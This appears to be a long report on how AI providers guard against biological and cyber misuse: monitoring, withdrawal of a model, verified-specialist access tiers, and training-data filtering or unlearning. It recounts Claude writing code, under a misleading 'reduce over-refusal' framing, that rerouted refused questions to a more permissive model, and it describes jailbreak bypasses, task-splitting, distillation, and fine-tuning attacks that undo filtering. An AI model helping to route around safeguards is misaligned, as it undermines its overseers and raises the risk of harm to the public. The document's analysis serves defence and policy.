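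In May, a classifier blocked every exchange related to a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic still investigated because the work was due to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

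Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that if Claude would refuse a question, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as reducing over-refusal.

In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models had limited this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had given mostly clerical help. A third account looked like one user but served more than a dozen customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening the virus, although the same knowledge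 could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it banned several of the accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that researchers conceal sensitive work from AI companies and that investigators can sometimes find it, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and most technical details, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

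### Changing or withdrawing access after release

Besides banning accounts, the provider of a closed model can correct a safeguard after release or withdraw the model altogether.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the 5.1 versions, they were one model with different safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it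 shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added little risk. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter didn't give specific details of its concern.

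Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often. In September Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the newest version produces 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets users search for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them.

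The suspension shows that a provider can withdraw a closed model within hours, but also that withdrawal can be a blunt measure. Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Kahn also quotes critics who thought the company had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was.

Providers can also change safeguards without attracting such attention, as the shifts SecureBio measured in BioTIER scores showed. Anyone who relies on a closed model's safeguards therefore has to keep testing them.

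### What these controls can't prevent

A misuser can split a dangerous project into requests that each look innocent. For example, Anthropic found a procurement manager in Moscow using Claude to obtain goods for Russian defence customers. The manager's requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers each looked mundane. Monitoring can reveal the pattern if the provider can connect the accounts that the requests come from. It is much less likely to do so if the misuser spreads the requests over several providers, because each receives only part of the project.

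Someone could also steal the weights, which would put the thief in the same position as anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

A competitor may not need a closed model's weights to copy its capabilities, because it can train its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges for this purpose between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, working through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also says that distilling a leading model can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. These are one company's accusations against a competitor, but the risk applies to any closed model that answers questions at scale.

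Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy somewhat, because a provider has to keep conversations to look for patterns in them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. Forrester warned that safety monitoring now came close to "potential government visibility" of customers' data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back.

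In September Anthropic announced a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic says this gives customers complete privacy and still prevents misuse. It will begin introducing the system later in the autumn, and until then eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without data retention. The platform behind the chikungunya research had used a service with the same privacy protection to hide its users' conversations.

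## Giving verified specialists access that the public does not get

A safeguard that blocks a whole field of biology also blocks people who study poisons to make medicines. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Trusted access lets a provider make exceptions for such people by considering who they are as well as what they request.

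### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital's security team wants Claude to take apart malicious software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and this work falls under the lowest, Defense Access. Individuals as well as organisations can apply for it. The hospital gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes what its team does and how it will use Claude. The employee who applies needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The hospital must also confirm that its staff need more than a password to log in and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days.

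If Anthropic approves the application, it loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on several Claude models for that account but leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. At every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps the hospital's conversations by default so that people can review the ones its automated systems flag.

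The higher tiers require more proof. Red Team Access lets testers break into systems with the owner's permission and write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Only organisations can apply, and each can enrol up to 75 people. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people per organisation, covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each of those applications with the US government.

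Approved users can lose access if they stop meeting the provider's conditions. OpenAI told individuals in its cybersecurity programme to add a physical security key to their accounts by 1 October 2026 or lose access. Anyone who later turns off the required login protection can lose approval and has to verify their identity again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

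### The cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic began by choosing which organisations got access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release generally, to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

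In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company looked for partners whose software many others depend on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. In October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants through the Cyber Verification Program and announced that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier.

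OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of a product line called Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue users get fewer refusals for defensive work on models such as GPT-6 Sol. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, only organisations approved for Red get fewer refusals. Red also unlocks models built for cybersecurity, although the strongest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. A hospital with Blue access therefore has to choose between a newer model with the same safeguards the public gets and an older one that refuses less.

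### The biology programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic have designed their biology programmes differently. OpenAI built a separate model for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind, which it announced in April (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Organisations that don't need OpenAI's most capable biology model can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use its ordinary models for legitimate biological work.

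OpenAI also gives GPT-Rosalind free to selected teams that work on defences against pandemics and biological attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists early partners such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI. Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller commercial teams can apply if their project clearly benefits the public.

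Anthropic releases one model under two names. The public can use Fable 5.1, which passes requests for penetration testing, exploits and professional life-science research to weaker Opus models. Vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that works the same way. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

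The difference between the two versions is large for some biologists. When Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to bind to 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field today. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but a biologist using it can't get this help. Researchers in other fields probably lose little by using Fable. On a general test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the gap came from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

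Because Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, anyone who fully bypasses Fable's safeguards gets all of Mythos's capabilities, whereas someone who jailbreaks an ordinary OpenAI model still doesn't have GPT-Rosalind. Roland and colleagues propose reducing this risk by training the hazardous knowledge into modules that a provider can switch off.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What the provider monitors or controls |
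|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Verified adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | Some safety filters stay on; approval doesn't exempt users from data retention |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus specialised cyber models | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber works only from approved network addresses |
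| OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* | Organisations with a business agreement; US university laboratories on a separate plan | A specialised life-science model | Only approved users, under OpenAI's safety and compliance rules |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Fewer blocks on tasks such as malware analysis and incident response | Conversations kept by default; people review automated flags |
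| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations that can prove they do authorised testing | Exploit development; at the top tier, tests of critical infrastructure | As for Defense Access, plus background checks and a cap on users |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Looser biology safeguards, including on Mythos models | Mythos conversations kept for 30 days by default |

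### What verification recovers and what one mistake costs

The classifier in the earlier example wrongly blocked 50,000 biology conversations a year and caught 9.5 of the 10 malicious ones. Suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 come from people the provider could verify, such as university virologists and vaccine developers, and that the provider stops applying the classifier to people it has verified.

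| | No verification | Every verified person is honest | One of the 10 malicious conversations comes from a verified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate conversations blocked | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious conversations answered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Innocent flags for each malicious one | About 5,300 | About 1,050 | About 1,170 |

Verification removes four-fifths of the wrongful blocks. Each remaining flag is also more likely to indicate real misuse, because most of the innocent people who used to trigger flags no longer do. Reviewing the remaining 10,000 flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours a year instead of more than 8,000.

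If one malicious person passes verification, the expected number of malicious conversations that get an answer almost triples. At the earlier figure of $10 in lost time for each wrongful block, verification saves legitimate users $400,000 a year. If each answered malicious conversation adds $1 million of expected harm, one bad approval costs about $950,000, so the programme is worthwhile only if the chance of one is below about 42% a year. If the harm is $50 million, the chance must be below about 0.8%.

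These limits depend heavily on the assumption that the average block costs $10, or a few minutes of someone's time. A block that delays a vaccine project for a day costs far more. If the average block costs $500, verification is worth $20 million a year, and the acceptable chance of a bad approval in the $50 million case rises from 0.8% to 42%. A provider therefore needs to know the value of the blocked research, as well as the danger of misuse, to decide how strict its checks should be.

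The example understates the risk from a misuser who has passed verification, since they have little reason to stop after one conversation. It also leaves out the logs and the remaining safeguards that real programmes keep, which reduce the risk. A provider can limit the damage from a bad approval by blocking the most dangerous requests for everyone, as BioTIER recommends for its catastrophe set.

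### Select Agents and DNA orders

Governments and companies vetted biologists long before language models existed. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, obtained plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. Congress responded by ordering controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. It tightened them after mailed letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001.

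Under the resulting Select Agent rules, a US laboratory must register with the government before it can hold any of the listed pathogens and toxins. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and approval lasts at most three years. The laboratory must keep records of what it holds, and government inspectors visit it.

These rules control physical samples, which someone has to store and which inspectors can look for. A user can copy an AI model's answer in a second, and a provider that withdraws a user's access can't take back what the user has already learned. Unlike an inspector, the provider can watch every use as it happens, but it has no access to the FBI's databases and can't visit the laboratory to see whether the work matches the application.

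Companies that make DNA to order offer a closer commercial parallel. Many check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If there is a match, they ask about the customer's institution and purpose before they ship anything. (SecureDNA and Fourth Eon, according to The Decoder, now use GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening.)

The comparison fails because a DNA company can check a sequence against a list, while a question about why an experiment keeps failing may match nothing on a list, even if the experiment is dangerous. A DNA company also asks for a reason when an order is suspicious, whereas the AI programmes mostly approve an account in advance and then loosen its safeguards for a whole class of work. An AI provider could do the same as the DNA companies by asking even verified users to justify unusually risky requests.

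### False credentials, insiders and stolen accounts

A letterhead like Harris's would be less likely to work today. Anthropic asks testing firms for evidence from registries and accreditation bodies, and checks that the name on it matches the applicant. A small firm without such accreditation can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work. This lets honest new firms into the programme, but an impostor could also qualify by spending a year building a real company.

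Verification can also fail without anyone lying. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification of individual Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It didn't say whether the error had let in people who should have failed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that when OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers in August, it also planned stronger barriers against unauthorised users.

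Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any credential check. Background checks and limits on the number of users make it less likely that such a person gets access, but once he has it, the provider depends on its logs and on colleagues who notice something wrong.

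Several of the rules guard against stolen accounts. The extortionists in Anthropic's survey of misuse used one customer's access key for about three weeks. A key that expires after seven days would have cut them off sooner, unless they could steal the next one too. OpenAI requires a physical key so that a thief with only the password can't log in. Neither measure helps much if the thief controls a computer where the real user is already logged in.

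An approved customer might also pass access on to others, as the platform behind the chikungunya research did with ordinary Claude accounts. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from sharing or reselling access. Anthropic requires a separate review before an approved security firm can serve clients. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's own staff use Claude and the client sees only the finished work.

Neither company states in its cyber programme's terms how many applicants it approves or how many approved users it later removes for abuse. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the chance of a bad approval is closer to 42% or to 0.8%.

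### Approval during an emergency

In July, Hugging Face needed help with a live attack within hours, but its requests were blocked. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, which covers incident response, within two days. That is fast for a check of identity and purpose, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a weekend. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and high demand has slowed reviews. Customers who use Claude through a cloud company wait about five more business days for a Mythos model.

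Organisations would ideally apply before an attack, but one that has never had a serious incident may not know it needs to. OpenAI has sometimes approached victims itself. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes how, after attacks on US water systems, the company offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits. Teams used this to find and fix weaknesses while the water kept running. This approach works better in emergencies than an application form, but it depends on the provider hearing about the attack and deciding that the victim matters.

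Both companies warn approved users that the safeguards may still block some legitimate work, so a security team that plans to rely on trusted access needs to test it on realistic material in advance.

### Small and foreign institutions

The programmes fit large American organisations best. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's separate GPT-Rosalind plan for university laboratories is limited to the United States, so laboratories elsewhere need to get access through an institution with a business agreement. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. As in the H5N1 dispute, some of the people who most need access may work in countries that get it last.

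Cost is only one barrier to specialist access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published in August, announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. But biologists and chemists who accepted were still limited to Opus models for professional research, because the programme that would give them access to Mythos had only just enrolled its first participants.

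The companies have since widened access. OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise Daybreak for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and it plans to extend its support for frontline defenders to partner countries. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic is instead building the model into security tools that hospitals and utilities already use, so a small hospital can benefit without passing its own review. This works well for routine scanning but is less helpful to an independent researcher with an unusual question, who needs to use the model directly.

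### Companies as judges of legitimacy

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Their criteria give them wide discretion. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion probably favours well-known firms. If an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, its support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

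The companies also compete with some of the people they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses a Mythos model to find flaws in customers' software, but it doesn't yet let outside firms use the programme to build products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. This rule has a safety reason, since a customer who can prompt the model has much of the access that vetting is meant to control, but it also gives Anthropic an advantage.

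A similar conflict may arise in biology. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Anthropic has built a laboratory and intends to run its own drug programmes, starting with diseases the industry finds unprofitable. It could soon be deciding whether a rival drug developer may use its strongest biology model. Nothing suggests that it has turned anyone down for being a competitor, but a rejected company would have no easy way to find out whether that was the reason.

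OpenAI's reply to the general objection is that waiting is also dangerous. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will increasingly use AI and that trusted defenders everywhere should have strong models before attackers do. That is a good reason to give many people access quickly, but it doesn't explain why a company should choose them.

The US government already takes part in some of these decisions, through Anthropic's Specialized Access tier and its biology programme. The government brings knowledge of hostile groups that a company may lack, but its involvement won't reassure a foreign university that worries about being shut out for political reasons. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects. Such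 a body could hold every provider's applicants to one standard and wouldn't be judging its own competitors, but it couldn't control who uses an open-weight model.

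## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of an open-weight model by filtering its training data

Trusted access works only while a provider controls who can use the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the only restrictions left are those the developer built into them, and a little fine-tuning can remove a trained refusal. Some developers of open-weight models therefore filter hazardous material out of the training data. If a model never learned how a dangerous pathogen behaves, an attacker can't get that knowledge by removing its refusals. The attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable text, computing power and some skill. Tamper resistance measures how much of these the attacker needs.

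### Why unlearning is usually shallow

Removing knowledge from a finished model would be more convenient than filtering, because a developer who filters badly has to pretrain the model again. One widely used unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the finished model a little further on hazardous and ordinary text to change the numbers it computes internally as it reads. For hazardous text, the training pushes these numbers towards a random pattern, so the later parts of the model get no useful information from them. For ordinary text, it keeps the numbers close to their original values.

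The model then does badly on hazardous questions, but the knowledge may still be there. Garbling a signal inside a model takes a much smaller change than removing everything pretraining stored across billions of weights, and further fine-tuning can reverse that small change. The WikiText result described in the first section supports this explanation, because circuit breaking works in a similar way and the Wikipedia articles that undid it probably didn't teach the model the missing biology.

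*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared RMU with filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At first the RMU model looked safer because it was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Fine-tuning it on medical papers removed most of that difference almost immediately. To match an unfiltered model, it needed about two-thirds as much medical text as a model trained on filtered documents, and about a thirteenth as much as the most resistant filtered model. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

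### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of filtering against biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as a stand-in for hazardous biology, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and approved the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two.

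A small classifier then checked only the documents that the word search had flagged, so it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 examples of hazardous-looking biology, ordinary biology and general text so that it could keep harmless articles that mentioned pathogens.

For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a second model, they used the classifier only in a short final stage with higher-quality text, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so any difference between them should come from what the text contained.

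To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On tests of general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

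The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous-looking documents, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

But the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which might cost $100 to $200 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text will be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

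Filtering may well stop a novice working alone, but it is less of an obstacle for a specialist, who already knows which papers matter. If one person adds the knowledge back, that person can publish the altered model for others to download.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping this would make the model harder to correct later. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous-looking documents with errors and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

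These models were small and had no chatbot training, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version scored 50% on the original test. The experiment is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than the alternatives in models of that size, but it can't show how well filtering would work in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. They report that filtering reduced harmful capability by 33%.

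The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the hazardous questions correctly, 8.7 percentage points better than guessing. The filtered model scored 30.8%, or 5.8 points better than guessing. Filtering therefore removed 2.9 points, a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. That drop is larger than the measurement error, but the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove. Filtering caused no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

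According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

Filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology results. If it had worked, OpenAI's closed model o4-mini should have beaten gpt-oss on biology tests, because it has similar general abilities and OpenAI hadn't reduced the biology in its training data in the same way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss's biology performance was "not off trend", and concludes that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". It also suggests, more hopefully, that an attacker may not gain much by putting the biology back. Alternatively, the filter may have been too narrow or missed too much, but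 outsiders can't check this without knowing what OpenAI removed.

Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies mentioned filtering, but none described precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

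### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. In the version that worked best, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and left the rest of the document unchanged. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

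In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training the model against the unwanted subject, again medicine, while it was still learning everything else. They first removed the most medical 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that used the most medical of the removed documents. This added step, called gradient ascent, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts medical text worse, whereas an ordinary step adjusts them so that it predicts the next token better.

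They tested four sizes of model, the largest with about 1 billion weights. To measure tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for the largest size. The first two columns of figures show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one before fine-tuning, measured by how little probability it gave to correct answers.

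| Method | Added error, medical questions | Added error, biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

An attacker needed more tokens to undo suppression than to undo document filtering alone, and the gap grew with model size, from about 3 times as many in the smallest model to about 20 times in the largest. RMU did more damage than suppression to medical answers before the attack, but an attacker could undo it with less than a tenth as much text. Suppression also did less harm than RMU or token filtering to biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

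The absolute numbers are much less impressive. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or perhaps 15 to 20 books, and only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every method eventually failed. When Glarou and Jaggi ran the attack for longer and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model ended up no better protected than the token-filtered one. They trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the comparison.

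These results appear to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. But the two studies probably measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict medical prose fairly well by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. The 20-fold figure is therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how long an attacker would need to restore a dangerous capability.

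### What legitimate users lose

Rathi and Radford chose to filter out medicine because even fairly small models can learn some of it, and they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. Nobody is proposing that developers remove medicine from their models, but the results suggest what virologists would lose if a developer filtered virology just as thoroughly.

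The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from US medical licensing exams and Indian medical entrance exams. The models with token filtering also answered far fewer common health questions correctly than the unfiltered model did. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. Patients might believe wrong answers like these, and doctors would get no help from such a model.

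A developer can reduce this danger by training the model to refuse questions about the missing subject. After this training, the model with the most thorough token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model trained the same way, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering learned to refuse less selectively and turned down many ordinary requests too. Users who are refused know to look elsewhere, but they still don't have an answer.

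Filtering withholds knowledge from everyone who uses the model, including specialists, because it happens before there are any users to tell apart. A researcher wrongly blocked by a closed model can appeal or apply for trusted access, but someone who downloads a filtered model has no such option.

*Deep Ignorance* can't show how large this loss would be in practice. Its test of harmless biology covered school and college courses but left out virology, which overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The finding that filtering did no measurable harm to other abilities is therefore reassuring for most people, but it provides little evidence about the effect on virologists, who are most likely to notice a loss. A better test would use harmless virology questions like those in BioTIER's related biology set.

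Specialists can recover some of what they lose by giving the model the relevant papers, since a filtered model can still use documents in its prompt. A laboratory with programming staff can also fine-tune the model on its own literature. A clinician or student without technical help may not be able to do either. Attackers would use the same methods, so any improvement in tamper resistance also makes the model harder for an honest laboratory to adapt.

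### When the loss is acceptable

BioTIER's three sets of questions are a rough guide to when an open-weight developer should accept this loss to legitimate users. A model shouldn't answer the catastrophe set even for a verified virologist, so removing that knowledge takes almost nothing from legitimate users. Removing the knowledge covered by the related biology set would take a lot from them and reduce risk only slightly. The dual-use set is the difficult case, because verified researchers need those answers and an open-weight developer can't give them to researchers alone.

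Filtering out dual-use material is easier to justify if few people need the material, those people can get it from a closed model through trusted access, and the developer is mainly worried about novices and lone specialists. It is harder to justify if the material is part of everyday laboratory work or if closed models exclude many people who need it. The trusted access programmes favour large American organisations, so filtering does more harm to researchers elsewhere, who may depend on open-weight models. If the main worry is a well-resourced group, filtering gives up legitimate uses for a safeguard that the group probably has the resources to undo.

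The provider of a closed model seldom has to make this tradeoff, because it can control access instead. Filtering may still be worthwhile for material that no customer should receive, since it would also limit what someone could do with stolen weights.

A closed provider that wants more protection can, as Rathi and Radford suggest, give the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The provider could make the second model by teaching the filtered one the missing material instead of training from scratch. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. GRAM and selective gradient masking serve a similar purpose by keeping the hazardous knowledge in a separable part of a single model.

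### Mislabelled data

A filter can remove harmless documents or miss hazardous ones, and both mistakes matter when hazardous text is so rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 400 million documents in *Deep Ignorance* is hazardous (an invented proportion), for a total of 40,000. Removing 8.42% of all the documents removes about 34 million, so even a filter that catches every hazardous document discards more than 800 harmless ones for each. If it misses 5% of the hazardous documents, the model still trains on 2,000 of them.

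The few hazardous passages that a filter misses may be enough to teach the model something. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their training data and found that when a filter is fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors makes it much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but in their tests this also made the models worse at other subjects. Rathi and Radford also warn that very large models might learn a dangerous capability from a handful of examples that would barely affect a small model.

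A classifier can also do well in testing and badly on real data. Chen and colleagues tested six methods on example documents written by AI models, and the best was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet given written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think the real documents may have differed too much from the AI-written ones.

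Suppression makes some of these mistakes worse. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless biology paper, the model merely isn't trained on it, but if DETER uses the same paper in its added steps, it trains the model to be worse at that biology.

### Agents that search the web

An agent can look up what its training data left out, and the open-book test described in the first section suggests that a filtered model could use much of what it found. Filtering probably still hinders an agent somewhat, because a model that knows little virology may not know what to search for or notice that a paper is wrong or out of date. Rathi and Radford also point out that a model has to reason at greater length about subjects it doesn't know, which gives a monitoring system more to examine. That helps the provider of a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor the copies that other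 people run on their own computers.

How much protection remains depends on how easily an agent can gather the hazardous knowledge. If a clear account is available online, the agent may need only minutes to replace what the filter removed. If the knowledge is spread across many technical papers, the agent has to find, judge and combine them, and a model trained without material on the subject should be worse at all three. None of these filtering experiments tested an agent on a task like that.

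### Biological sequence models

Some open-weight models, such as Evo 2, learn from genetic sequences instead of prose. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token, and biologists use such models to study mutations and design new sequences. Evo 2's training data excludes the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

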